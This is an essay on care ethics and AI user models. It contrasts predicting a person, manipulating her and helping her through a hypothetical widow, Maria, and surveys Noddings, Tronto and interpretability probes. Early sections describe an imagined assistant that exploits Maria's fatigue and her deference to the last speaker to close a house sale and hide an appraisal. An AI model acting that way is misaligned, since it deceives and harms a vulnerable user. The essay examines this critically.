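# Predicting a Person and Acting for Their Good in Care Ethics and Machine Motivation

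## One understanding of a person, three uses

Care ethics is the tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships of need and response between particular people, whereas most rival theories start from universal rules or the sum of good and bad consequences. It emerged in the 1980s from the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes its aim as maintaining these relationships by promoting the well-being of caregivers and the people they care for. Caring for a person requires understanding her, but so does predicting what she will do or cheating her. Software now holds detailed profiles of its users, so the question of what caring adds to understanding applies to machines too.

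Suppose that Maria, who is 71 and recently widowed, asks an assistant late on a Sunday whether to accept a cash offer for her house. Three systems might be answering, and all of them know that she is tired, lonely, and inclined to agree with whoever spoke last. The first predicts that she will probably accept. The second uses what it knows to close the sale that night. It keeps her company for a while, mentions how much work an empty house is, and makes sure that it speaks last. The third uses the same knowledge to help her decide well. It suggests waiting until morning because she is tired, and it asks what she wants before offering a view because she tends to agree with the last speaker.

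Each of these systems has a user model, meaning whatever it holds about the person it is dealing with, in stored notes or in its internal workings. According to the survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), the term dates from the late 1970s, when one early program sorted people into stereotypes and guessed their preferences from those. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, define it more narrowly, as the information about a user that a system brings into a decision, whatever its storage format. On their definition, a note about Maria's widowhood that the assistant never uses in a reply is memory but not part of the user model. The wider sense is more convenient here because it leaves open whether and how a system uses what it holds.

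Predictive use of a user model means using it to say what the person will do, feel or choose. Manipulative use means exploiting the person's weaknesses to steer her toward an end not chosen for her sake. Beneficial use means finding and doing what is good for the person, because it is good for her.

### Why accuracy does not separate them

Maria is invented, but her situation is common enough. ProPublica's May 2023 investigation, *Ugly Truth Behind We Buy Ugly Houses*, describes HomeVestors, an American company whose franchisees buy houses for cash. Its training manual teaches them to build rapport with an owner in order to "find the pain". One former franchisee asked a man in Atlanta why he needed to sell so fast and learned, as a friend asking the same question would have, that the man's mother was dying in a hospice 1,400 miles away.

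The investigation's main case is Corrine Casanova, an 82-year-old widow with dementia, who signed a contract to sell her house for $275,000. An appraiser later valued it at $440,000. Her son David's father had warned him that she could seem well for about five minutes, and David used that knowledge to try to protect her. The case is not clear evidence of manipulation, because the buyer disputes that she showed any sign of impairment, and HomeVestors denies targeting the elderly and forbids purchases from people who cannot understand what their house is worth. The manual is better evidence, because it teaches people to look for distress and explains that distress makes a purchase more likely.

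Inman's *Realeflow's latest listing prediction solution is ready for rollout* (2024) describes commercial software that scores houses for property investors. It estimates, among other things, the probability that a house will sell at a discount within 90 days. The industry relies on signals that include divorce and death in the household. Such a score harms nobody by itself. An investor could use it to decide whose door to knock on, and a housing counsellor could use it to reach the same people before they sign anything.

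Suppose the systems are wrong about Maria, and she is in fact wide awake and stubborn. The forecast fails, the sales talk annoys her, and the gentle advice to sleep on it wastes her time. All three would do better with a more accurate picture of her, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. They differ in what counts as success. The forecast succeeds if it matches what Maria does, the sales talk if she signs, and the advice if she decides well, whether or not she sells.

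Suppose a new appraisal values Maria's house far above the offer. The forecasting system revises its estimate of what she will do, the closing system has a reason to keep the report from her, and the helping system has a reason to show it to her. These responses distinguish the systems better than their recommendations alone, because a quick sale is sometimes the right choice. An Oklahoma regulator quoted in ProPublica's guide for homeowners, *Want to Sell Home for Cash*, warns that cash buyers are in a position to do what is best for themselves, not for the seller. ProPublica adds that the two sometimes coincide. The helping system would give Maria advice close to the guide's, which is to sign nothing that day, ask an estate agent for a free estimate, and pay $300 to $500 for an appraisal if she can afford it.

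Some protections work without anyone having to know the buyer's motive. ProPublica reported that in 2024 HomeVestors began requiring its franchises to give sellers three days to cancel and to encourage them to consult someone they trust. These requirements help a tired seller, but they don't answer the question about the buyer's motive.

### Ultimate and instrumental motives

The words "because it is good for her" in the definition of beneficial use rely on the distinction between instrumental and ultimate desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and therefore wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental, because they have it only because they think it will get them something else they want. Chains of such desires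 must end somewhere, or they would run in a circle or go on forever. The desire at the end is ultimate, meaning that the person wants its object for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses "desire" for any motivational state of mind, so an ultimate desire for someone's good need not come with a warm feeling.

An assistant could give Maria excellent advice because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions. On Sunday night it might respond exactly as the helping system does, word for word. The distinction matters in practice because this assistant gives good advice only for the sake of revenue. If bad advice ever sold more subscriptions, it would have no reason left to give good advice.

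The closing system need not serve anyone's greed. Even if its end were a home for a young family that the buyer sincerely wants to help, it would still be manipulating Maria, because it would work on her weak points for an end unrelated to her good. Some ultimate motives are neither selfish nor kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists revenge, which Bishop Joseph Butler discussed in 1726, and the desire to do one's duty. An assistant that always advises waiting a day, purely because that is the rule, would protect Maria without aiming at her good.

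Piccinini and Schulz (2019), as reported in the encyclopedia, argue that a desire's origin matters as well as its aim. If a creature has an ultimate desire for another's well-being because it was rewarded for having it, they count the desire as altruistic only in a "non-classical" sense. This complicates the case of any system that learns from reward. The definition of beneficial use is more lenient, since only the motive's current aim counts.

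### Describing the world and changing it

A motive is a different kind of state from a belief about how things are. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. As Thompson (1998) summarises it in *Intention*, if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list and the shopper changes what is in his basket. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls a list descriptive when it has to match the world and directive when the world has to match it. Beliefs are descriptive and can be true or false. Desires are directive, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes them as satisfied or unsatisfied.

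One entry in the detective's list is that Maria agrees with whoever spoke last. This alone doesn't determine whether a system should speak last. To act on the entry, the system also needs a directive state, such as a goal, and two systems with identical entries can have quite different directive states.

Philosophers have had trouble turning this contrast into a definition. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the believer has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to persist and move the person to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give the counterexample of a driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. If Smith answers that a perception counts only when the driver believes it, he is using belief to define belief. They also describe a fan whose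 desire for her team to win disappears whenever the team starts losing. These are good objections to a definition, but they are much weaker against a rough working contrast, which is all Maria's case needs.

Millikan's own complication, that some states are both descriptive and directive, is more serious for the study of machines. When a hen makes her food call, she tells her chicks that food is here and also brings them running. The chicks probably don't need a separate belief about food and desire to eat. A sales system could work the same way. A pattern that registers Maria's tiredness might directly make the system more likely to press her to sign, with no goal stored elsewhere.

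Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, would probably call such a pattern a trigger, meaning a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. She counts a directive state as a representation only when it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. By that test, a program that produces kind words whenever a user sounds sad has shown only a trigger. A system with Maria's good as its goal would reassure her on one occasion and ask an awkward question about the price on another.

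Observing a system's behaviour reveals its goals best when its beliefs are already known. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and his definition of belief refers back to desire. In Maria's case the beliefs are given, so conduct reveals the goals. With a real language model neither is given, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that any attribution of beliefs and goals to one is badly underdetermined. *AI Wellbeing* nevertheless finds that almost every theory it considers suggests that agents built on language models can have both. The two positions are compatible, because a system might have goals that no one can identify from its behaviour.

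### Activations, probes and steering

If a model's conduct leaves its motive open, a natural next step is to look at its internal computation. A language model turns text into numbers, computes with them in a series of stages (layers), and turns the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are called activations (see *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a short account from the Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group). The open model examined in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 5,120 activations per layer for each word or piece of a word. When such a model reads the last word of Maria's message, those 5,120 numbers reflect that word and much of what came before it. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as her age or her mood.

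A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. They collect texts for which they know the answer, record the activations, and look for weights that separate the cases. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With three activations of 2, −1 and 3, and weights for "tired" of 0.5, 1 and 2, the score would be 1 − 1 + 6 = 6. A higher score would mean stronger signs of tiredness. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes one such reading, in which a pattern linked to the word "afraid" grew stronger in the company's model Claude as the dose of Tylenol that a user reported rose to dangerous levels.

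Steering means adding or removing a pattern while the network runs, to see how its output changes. Adding the three weights above to the three activations gives 2.5, 0 and 5, and raises the score for "tired" from 6 to 11.25. The higher score follows from arithmetic, but only an experiment can show whether the model then writes differently to Maria. Steering does sometimes change what a model writes. When Chen and colleagues set a chatbot's representation of its user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before.

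The best way to read a concept in a network can also differ from the best way to change the network's output. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) defines a probe's job as showing that a simple classifier can recover the information, but the network itself may not use it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared reading and changing in three models, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. The pattern that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed the output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

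### Two questions

The helping system could not have helped Maria without understanding her, but the closing system had the same understanding, so care must require something more. Care ethicists disagree about what that is. For Noddings, the carer receives the other person on that person's own terms and sets aside her own motives. Diemut Bubeck holds that care requires no emotional attachment and consists in meeting, face to face, needs that people cannot meet for themselves.

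A probe for loneliness would give the same reading in all three of Maria's systems, because they have the same understanding of her. To find out which use a system makes of that understanding, researchers would have to examine how it connects to what the system does next. If the connection works like the hen's call, there may be no separate goal for a probe to find.

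## Attention and motivational displacement

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, considers a Mr. Smith who pays for his elderly mother's place in a nursing home but never visits, writes or telephones. Most people would hesitate to say that he cares. In another case, a married man learns that the married woman he loves has fallen ill. He stays away because his arrival would cause her trouble, but he plainly cares. Noddings concludes that no list of actions can settle who cares, so she looks at what happens in the carer, where she identifies engrossment and motivational displacement (p. 16). In engrossment, which she later renamed attention, the carer receives what another person feels and wants before judging or planning. In motivational displacement, the carer's energy to act goes to that person's needs instead of her own projects.

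Engrossment need not be intense or lasting. A carer may be engrossed in a stranger who wants to use her telephone for as long as he needs it. In a lifelong relation, engrossment can lie dormant for long periods.

### Receiving and projecting

Noddings was wary of calling engrossment "empathy", as many people would, because her dictionary defined empathy as a power of projecting one's own personality into the thing one contemplates. Someone who projects treats another person's situation as a set of facts and asks how she herself would feel in it. For example, an adviser who had always found big houses a nuisance would tell Maria to sell if he asked what he would do in her position. The carer Noddings describes on page 30 sets aside the temptation "to analyze and to plan". She takes in the other person's way of seeing and feeling, so that for a while she has it alongside her own.

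Noddings imagines a lunch at which a colleague she has little professional respect for begins to talk about his time in the wartime navy. He describes how he felt about his treatment there and how those feelings led him to become a teacher. She finds herself seeing the scene as he saw it. Her professional opinion of him doesn't change, and she knows she would have behaved differently in the navy, but she can never again be completely without regard for him. So receiving a person doesn't require agreeing with him, and it differs from imagining oneself in his place.

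### Where the carer's energy goes

On page 33, Noddings adds that caring involves more than feeling. The carer's "motive energy" flows toward the other person and perhaps, though not necessarily, toward his ends. A mother may properly refuse her child a strawberry sundae just before dinner, but she should still consider it from his point of view as well as her own. Some days her own reasons will seem stuffy and she will give in. In *Caring in education* (2005), Noddings repeats that a carer need not approve of everything the other person wants and may try to lead him to better values, but she has to start from the feelings and desires he has. In her later work, Noddings also distinguishes the needs a person expresses from those others assume he has.

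The carer wants to please the other person "for his sake" and not for his gratitude (Noddings 1984, p. 24). In the terms used for Maria's three systems, this is an ultimate motive. Noddings thinks an observer cannot see this motive directly, but she offers two signs of it. The first is that the carer's action turns out well for the person, or was reasonably likely to. The second is that the carer's conduct varies with the person and the circumstances. Noddings is suspicious of fixed routines, and describes a woman who professes to love animals but takes every stray to a shelter, where most of them die. A healthy cat might have preferred food, water and its freedom. Noddings admits that such signs are fallible, and a clever enough swindler could produce both for a time.

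Some of the conduct she recommends does not meet her own standard for caring. Some people's reality repels her, and she says plainly that she does not care for them. If she defends such a person's legal rights, she acts out of care for her "ethical self", her ideal of herself as someone who cares. She denies that this is mere self-interest, because the ideal grew out of caring for others and being cared for. That explains where the motive came from, but she still defends the person because of what she wants to be. She is more like the assistant that protects Maria by following a good rule than the one that aims at Maria's good.

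### The pupil who hates mathematics

The book's most useful case for separating care from manipulation involves a well-meaning teacher. On page 15, Noddings imagines herself teaching mathematics, which she loves, to a pupil who is doing badly and tells her he hates the subject. She decides she must help him love it so that he will do better. Research supports her reasoning, since pupils who enjoy a subject for its own sake tend to achieve more. Noddings calls the aim noble, but she says the boy has become "an object of study and manipulation" because the teacher never asked how it would feel to hate mathematics. The teacher assumed he would be fine once he was more like her.

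A caring teacher would begin with mathematics as her student sees it, as bleak, jumbled, frightening and above all boring, and ask what could induce someone who saw it that way to work at it. She would stop looking for rewards to pull him along or dazzling performances to change his attitude. They would struggle with the mathematics together. He might find his own reason to learn it, or he might openly reject it. If he stayed indifferent, she would not be disappointed in him.

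Noddings uses "manipulation" more broadly here than the definition applied to Maria, which requires an end not chosen for the person's sake. The teacher wants the boy's good, so her plan is better described as a failed attempt at beneficial use, in which she modeled his good on her own. But the case shows that someone with a benevolent aim can still treat a person in a way that is hard to distinguish from salesmanship. The teacher finds out what the boy dislikes, picks the attitude she wants him to have, and looks for something that will produce it.

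One might object that a pupil who drops mathematics at fourteen closes off careers he can't yet imagine, and that a teacher who accepts his indifference has let him down. Noddings (2012) discusses this worry more fully when she returns to the same pupil in *The caring relation in teaching*. The teacher has a duty to the school and to her subject, and she has other pupils who are ready to learn the syllabus. She should put the school's demands aside only temporarily, while she builds trust, perhaps by talking with him about something else. He may then cooperate in learning the mathematics, or they may agree that he can reasonably take another path. This is a sensible answer, though it requires time that many teachers don't have.

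Pupils read their teachers too. Page 71 of Noddings's book includes the educator John Holt's observation of a lesson with coloured rods. The black rod stands for seven and the blue for nine, and the teacher asks what fraction the blue is of the black. A girl named Barbara answers seven-ninths, and the teacher hesitates. Barbara reddens, stares at the teacher instead of the rods, and says nine-sevenths, which is correct. Holt saw no sign that she knew why. Noddings comments that a pupil like Barbara tries to see through the teacher's eyes because of her own needs, not because she is engrossed in the teacher. Barbara interpreted the hesitation correctly and used it to get her answer accepted.

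### The crying infant

Noddings (p. 31) describes how a mother whose baby cries feels that something is wrong, goes to the child, and speaks to it and comforts it before trying to work out what the matter is. The mother does not usually ask how she would feel if she were "wet to the ribs". While she looks for the cause, she keeps returning to a receptive state. She may ask the baby whether it has a pain, and though it can't answer, asking makes her go quiet and watch for a drawn-up knee or a fist in the mouth.

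Behavioural psychologists say that a response reinforces a behaviour if it makes the behaviour more likely in future. Some would warn a mother who comforts her crying baby that she is teaching the child to cry. Noddings calls this nonsense, arguing in part that comforting a baby does not increase its crying. She calls the contrary claim demonstrably false but offers no demonstration.

Her other argument is that someone who thinks about reinforcement is in a "manipulative mode", because she wants to change the child's behaviour, while a caring mother wants first to relieve its suffering. This argument doesn't depend on whether comforting increases crying. If it does increase crying a little, a mother who mainly wants quiet has a reason to stop comforting, while one who wants the baby to suffer less has a reason to look for a better way to relieve the suffering, or to put up with the noise.

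Noddings has an imaginary philosopher reply that the baby may not be suffering, and may just have got into the habit of crying at the same hour every night. This is a fair point. Parents can want to change a baby's habits for the baby's own sake, and knowing what reinforces crying would then help them. Knowing this is no more manipulative than knowing that Maria is tired, but Noddings worries about a parent who begins with that knowledge.

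### Turning points

Noddings says on pages 35 and 36 that instrumental thinking can enhance caring once the carer has committed herself to doing something. The carer's reasoning then serves her engrossment in the other person. A carer who never moved from receiving the other person to planning would be of little help.

To plan, however, the carer has to simplify the other person's situation into a problem by leaving out the complicated and troublesome parts, and his reality becomes data for her to analyse. Noddings considers this entirely appropriate as long as the carer recognises when she must turn back to the actual person. If she doesn't, she ends up caring "about a problem instead of a person".

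Noddings works through the case of Ms. Brown, whose child falls ill after she has promised to go to a concert with her husband. The child has a fever but is in no clear danger, and keeps asking whether Ms. Brown must go. Ms. Brown can reason about the risk, the promise and the wasted tickets. Then she stops and looks at her child and husband again. The child is still anxious, and the husband is annoyed but not hurt, so she stays at home. Noddings does not think the decision would be wrong even if the child were fast asleep half an hour later, because she judges it by how faithfully Ms. Brown responded to the needs she perceived.

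Organisations miss turning points more easily than individuals do. Noddings describes how "I must do something" becomes "Something must be done" once a group discusses a need, and how the people who then get the job may satisfy the rules without being present to anyone. In one of her examples, the parents of a bright girl ask her school to let her skip a grade. The staff answer pleasantly that professional parents always push their children and tend to overestimate them. That generalisation may well have been accurate for most parents the staff met, but it contained no information about this girl, who was large for her age, emotionally advanced and had a tested IQ above 160. The school psychologist, who did look at her, recommended that she move up.

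### Weil, Murdoch and the change of word

Noddings (2010), in *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, credits her idea of attention to Iris Murdoch and the French philosopher and Christian mystic Simone Weil. For Weil, attention means suspending one's thought and leaving it empty, ready to receive its object. Marini (2025), in *Ethics of Care*, explains that Weil distrusted active searching because an impatient mind fills itself with its own imaginings. Her model was the Good Samaritan, who stops and looks at a man whom robbers have left half dead, after two others have seen him and walked past. Noddings's carer asks Weil's question, "What are you going through?", sometimes aloud.

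Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist, took from Weil the idea of attention as a "just and loving gaze" directed at an individual, according to *Iris Murdoch and Simone Weil*. Her best-known example concerns a mother-in-law, M, and her daughter-in-law, D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* recounts how M behaves impeccably toward D but privately finds her brusque and tiresomely juvenile, and thinks that her son has married beneath him. In time M suspects herself of jealousy and snobbery, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see D as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch supposes that D has meanwhile moved away or died, so M has no further chance to treat her differently, but M's effort is still moral work.

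Murdoch thought that the main obstacle to seeing another person is fantasy, by which she meant a false picture that suits the person who holds it. A person who wants to help can still have such a fantasy, as the mathematics teacher did about her pupil. M's case also shows that attention can occur without motivational displacement, since there is nothing left for her to do for D. Noddings therefore has good reason to treat attention and displacement as separate conditions.

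Noddings gave up the word "engrossment" because some readers took it to mean infatuation. She replaced it with "receptive attention" and later just "attention", but by 2010 she thought that the change had lost something. A pupil preparing for a test attends closely to the teacher, but with a goal already set. The carer's attention has no such goal, and it leaves her open to being hurt by what she hears. In 2005 Noddings had already called this attention "not merely diagnostic", because it doesn't measure the person against an ideal chosen in advance. Dropping "receptive" matters a good deal, because "attention" alone also describes house buyers whose manual tells them to find the seller's pain, and who listen closely for whatever will help them buy.

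In her 2010 paper, Noddings says that the carer usually attends, feels something close to what the other person feels, undergoes displacement, and then responds. In an accident, the feeling may come first and draw the carer's attention. The sequence can also stop at shared feeling, which is evidently not enough to redirect a person's energy. Noddings feels for people suffering in distant countries, but when she looks at the pile of charity appeals on her desk, she finds the attempt at displacement "hopeless" because she cannot answer them all.

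### Tronto's four elements

A carer who pays attention and wants to help may still do the job badly. The political theorist Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), divides care into four phases and assigns a moral quality to each. Attentiveness is noticing that someone has a need. Responsibility is taking on the task of seeing to that need, even without having promised to, sometimes because nobody else will. Competence is doing the work of care well. Responsiveness concerns how the person receiving care reacts to it.

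Tronto takes her concept of attentiveness largely from Weil, but she thinks Weil exaggerated how far people can empty their minds, since language already shapes thought. She keeps Weil's idea of suspending one's own goals. A manager who orders everyone to arrive half an hour early, knowing that some of the staff have young children, has failed to be attentive in this sense.

Competence fills a gap in Noddings's account. Tronto imagines a school that orders a man who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and it seems harsh to blame him. But if his good intentions are enough, the people who assigned him can say they have taken care of the problem while the pupils learn nothing. In 1984 Noddings acknowledged that an ill-informed carer may do harm, but suggested that the fault still lay in the carer's engrossment, and asked whether the carer would be so careless on her own behalf.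 This explains harm done through carelessness, but not harm done through honest ignorance. Marini gives the example of someone who diligently waters a cactus every day and is killing it, and who would presumably treat his own cactus the same way. By 2005 Noddings was saying that caring implies competence, in the sense that teachers who listen to their pupils keep finding out how much more they need to know.

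Responsiveness guards against two dangers. People who need care are usually weaker than their carers, so a carer can abuse them or come to assume that she is entitled to define their needs. She can also presume that they are just like her. Tronto asks her to consider their position as they express it, instead of putting herself in their place.

Noddings had already given the cared-for person a role by stating, on page 69, that W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W cares for X. A mother whose son never notices her devotion may truly say that she cares, but the relation between them is incomplete. The son's recognition would show that her care had reached him, but not that it was good care. Suppose that Maria enjoys the company of the system that is trying to close the sale, and feels cared for. On Noddings's definition there is still no caring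 relation, because the first half of the condition fails, but Maria has no way of knowing that. Tronto's version gives more responsibility to the people around her, because someone should check what a carer is doing even if the vulnerable person seems content.

### How a carer can know that she has received

Noddings raises this difficulty herself on page 32 and says that her entire programme depends on the answer. She rejects the reply that reception can never be mistaken, because that would make her right by definition. Instead, she argues that receiving someone is not a claim to knowledge. A person with a sudden pain in her mouth may complain of toothache and later decide that it was neuralgia, but she was certainly in pain even though she was wrong about the cause. Likewise, a carer who misjudges someone has made a mistake in moving from feeling to assessment.

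Noddings's comparison between feeling *with* someone and being in pain is inadequate, because whether I am in pain depends only on me, while whether I am feeling with someone depends partly on him. She writes that when a baby cries and its mother feels that something is wrong, the feeling belongs to both of them. But the mother can be mistaken about what the baby feels, even though she cannot be mistaken about her own alarm. A carer who projects her feelings onto someone else has feelings just as vivid as one who receives his, and she may not be able to tell the difference by introspection. Noddings accepts that people can fail to receive another's feelings but does not say how they would find out.

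M tries to find out by asking herself whether jealousy or snobbery has distorted her picture of D. This is a useful check, because people often know which of their judgements are convenient, but it is limited. Murdoch supposes that M's new view of D is true but recognises that it need not be, and M may have replaced an unkind fantasy with a kind one. When Noddings discusses the example in 2010, she says that accuracy, from the perspective of care ethics, means seeing the other person in the best possible light. This is sound advice for someone who is prejudiced, but it is wrong as a general account of accuracy, because a mother who always sees her addicted son this way may not notice that he has started using again.

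Asking a person how he feels is usually better than assuming. By 2012 Noddings was warning that people are too quick to say they know how someone feels, and that a carer has to ask questions and think about the answers. This was a substantial revision of her 1984 view, in which she declined to treat reception as something that could be correct or incorrect. She now wanted carers to strive for accuracy. One weakness of asking is that people who depend on a carer have reasons to tell her what she wants to hear. Maria agrees with whoever spoke last, so she will say yes if an adviser asks whether he has understood her. He would learn more by asking again in the morning, or by finding out what she told her sister.

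### Whether displacement erases the carer

A carer who gives her energy to someone else's needs may seem to have little self left. Weil accepted something close to this. According to Marini, Weil understood the Samaritan's sympathy as a zero-sum exchange in which he consents to be less so that the other man can exist. *From desiring to inquiring*, an essay on attention in education, contrasts Weil's pure attention, in which no self remains, with Murdoch's, in which the self stays substantial.

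Noddings agrees with Murdoch. "I do not relinquish myself", she writes on page 33 of *Caring*, and she adds that she cannot excuse herself for what she does. The carer lends her energy but remains responsible for how she uses it. In 2010 Noddings specifies that carers put their own goals aside "temporarily". She also expects a carer to refuse outright if asked to spy on people or entrap them, and the carer needs commitments of her own to do so.

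Noddings knows that motivational displacement can go wrong. She thinks that parents who "live for" their children risk losing themselves, and that the children run the same risk. An overburdened carer may also find that her attention has moved to her own worries. If Mr. Smith says that he thinks of his mother constantly and that it is an awful burden, Noddings suggests that he has become the object of his own care. She recommends that a carer in this state pity herself, as she would pity someone else, until she can recover. A carer who has worn herself out has therefore stopped caring, even by Noddings's own standard.

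Other critics focus on who does the caring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in the early 1990s Puka, Card and Davion called care ethics a "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for a code in which oppressed people turn their own subservience into a virtue. Women do most care work and often lose money and power as a result. A theory that praises motivational displacement regardless of who cares for whom, and on what terms, may be praising women's subordination.

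Domestic violence is the hardest case. Noddings proposed surrounding an abusive husband with loving models who would not tolerate abuse, while supporting the wife and helping her see her own worth. Tronto replied that abusive husbands deliberately isolate their wives, and that many do not think of themselves as abusers. Tronto's argument is stronger, because a woman can attend to a violent husband, feel what he feels and devote her energy to his needs, and neither of Noddings's two conditions requires her to leave.

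Tronto considers the carer's own needs from the start. In her view, people cannot notice what others lack until their own needs are adequately met, and those who sacrifice themselves for others often end up feeling angry and cheated. Her account of responsiveness also includes balancing the needs of both parties. But neither attention nor displacement determines how much care one person owes another, and Tronto thinks that settling this requires a theory of justice and a fairer distribution of power.

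## Why caring needs an accurate picture of the person, and why the picture is not enough

Caring for someone includes trying to help them, and what helps them depends partly on who they are. A carer who misunderstands the person, however devoted she is, will help badly unless she is lucky, and may do no good at all. So a carer needs a picture of the person that can be right or wrong, and she has a reason to get it right.

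### The three premises

The first premise is true of only some needs. *Care ethics, needs-recognition, and teaching encounters* claims that at least some of the needs a carer should try to meet depend on the person's identity. It also distinguishes what someone is from who she is. An adviser who knows that Maria is a 71-year-old widow can guess that she may soon want a house without stairs, but he would have to know Maria herself to learn that she could not bear to leave the garden.

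Help can depend on even smaller facts. *Competing Conceptions of Caring and Teaching Ethics to Prospective Teachers* (Katz, 2007) retells Noddings's example of a mathematics teacher who stands beside a boy struggling with an equation. She follows his pencil so closely that she can almost feel it in her own hand. She steps in to keep his plan going, and offers her own method only if his fails and he asks for help. Two pupils stuck on the same line may need different hints if they are using different methods.

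Other needs are nearly universal, so a carer can assume them. *Identifying and responding to needs in education* (Noddings, 2005) includes food, water, shelter, safety, medical care and clothing among them. Someone handing out water after an earthquake needs to know almost nothing about the people in the queue. The argument therefore applies to much of caring, but not to every kind act.

The second premise is that misunderstanding leads to bad help. Noddings quotes an 11-year-old girl who avoided her teachers because they might see her bruises and feel sorry for her. Sometimes she misbehaved on purpose, so that any teacher who did see a bruise would think she deserved it. Even a devoted teacher who took the misbehaviour at face value would punish a child who was already being beaten. The teacher might still do some good by accident, if detention kept the girl safe for an hour.

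The third premise has to be stated carefully, because people can care about someone while being badly mistaken about them. A man who kills his cactus by overwatering it still cares about it. Caring well therefore requires accuracy, but caring itself requires only wanting to know if one is wrong. If I want you to recover for your own sake, and I believe the right treatment depends on which illness you have, I have a reason to find out which one it is. Someone who refuses to hear that her help is hurting may well want something else, such as to feel helpful.

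A swindler also wants an accurate picture of Maria, but he can leave out more than someone who cares about her. He needs to know what will get her to sign, while how she will feel about it in the spring matters to him only if it might lead her to sue.

### Evidence, forecast and stand-in

A carer can use a picture of a person in three ways. The first is as evidence of what the person needs, as when Maria's tiredness suggests that she needs time. The second is to forecast how an act will affect the person, for instance that news of the higher appraisal will upset Maria tonight and please her by Tuesday. The third is as a stand-in, which the carer consults instead of asking the person. An assistant uses its model of Maria as a stand-in when it declines the offer because the model predicts that she would have declined.

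A carer needs evidence and forecasts to keep helping someone, and mistakes in both tend to come to light. If Maria is not tired, she will say so when the assistant suggests waiting. If the news leaves her miserable on Tuesday, her reaction will show that the forecast was wrong. Mistakes are harder to catch when the carer uses a picture of the person as a stand-in for her, because the carer never asks her and she has no chance to correct them. For example, the assistant might have a note that Maria wants to live near her sister, when the two of them quarrelled in March. An assistant that used the note as evidence would mention the sister to Maria and soon hear about the quarrel, while one that used it as a stand-in would reserve a flat on the sister's street without asking her.

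The philosopher Milton Mayeroff, whose 1971 account of caring Katz sets beside Noddings's, thought that caring for a child sometimes means deciding for him, but that caring for an adult means helping him decide. The carer supplies information, suggests alternatives and points out consequences. If she makes the decision herself, she treats the adult as a child and denies his need to take responsibility for his own life. By this standard, even an assistant that always predicted Maria's choices correctly would wrong her if it acted on its predictions without asking.

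This is too strict as a general rule. People let a friend order for them in a restaurant, and Maria might be glad if someone else chose her electricity supplier. But she can delegate such decisions and take them back, and selling her home is a much larger matter. Some people, such as infants and unconscious patients, cannot answer, so someone has to act on a picture of them. Even then, a carer can treat the picture as provisional. The mother in Noddings's example has to guess why her baby is crying, but she watches for the drawn-up knee that would show she has guessed wrong.

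### The carer who is sure she knows best

Noddings's later work explains how well-meaning people come to rely on a stand-in for the person they are trying to help. She calls a need expressed if it comes from the person who has it, whether in words or in behaviour, and inferred if it comes from someone else. A teenager may express a need to learn a craft, while his father infers that he needs to go to college and therefore needs academic mathematics. Noddings grants that understanding an expressed need nearly always takes a little inference. She is concerned about inferred needs that have no basis in what the person has expressed, or that contradict it.

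Schools infer many of their pupils' needs before they have met the pupils. In an influential 1949 book, the educator Ralph Tyler defined a need as the gap between a learner's present condition and an acceptable norm. A school can measure precisely how far a child is from that norm, which somebody else chose, without learning anything about what she is trying to do.

Noddings later called such teachers "virtue carers." They are conscientious and often work very hard, but they act on the needs they assume their pupils have. Noddings thinks their efforts often misfire, and the pupils who most need a caring relation suffer most. Former pupils remember these teachers for saying "Some day you'll thank me for this!" That is a prediction, and it may even be correct, but the teacher uses it to end the conversation, and nobody can check it until after the pupil has left.

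Mayeroff's example of the same failing is a father who overprotects his child. Mayeroff says the father is responding more to his own needs than to the child's need to grow, whatever he believes he is doing. He doesn't trust the child and feels threatened by any sign of independence. This father probably knows a great deal about his child, including what frightens the child and what the child can't yet do. But his picture leaves out what he would least like to see, the child's need to manage without him.

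Carers should not simply do as they are told, because a want can be a passing whim. Noddings offers four criteria for treating a want as a need. The want should be stable over time or intense. It should serve an end that is desirable or at least harmless, and that would be hard to reach without the thing wanted. The people who would have to grant it should have the means to do so. And the person should be willing to contribute, as a child who wants a bicycle might save his allowance.

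The first two criteria are useful in Maria's case because an adviser can ask whether she wanted to sell last month as well as tonight, and what selling would allow her to do. The other two have more to do with what it is reasonable to ask of others than with what a person needs, since a hungry man still needs food when nobody nearby has any.

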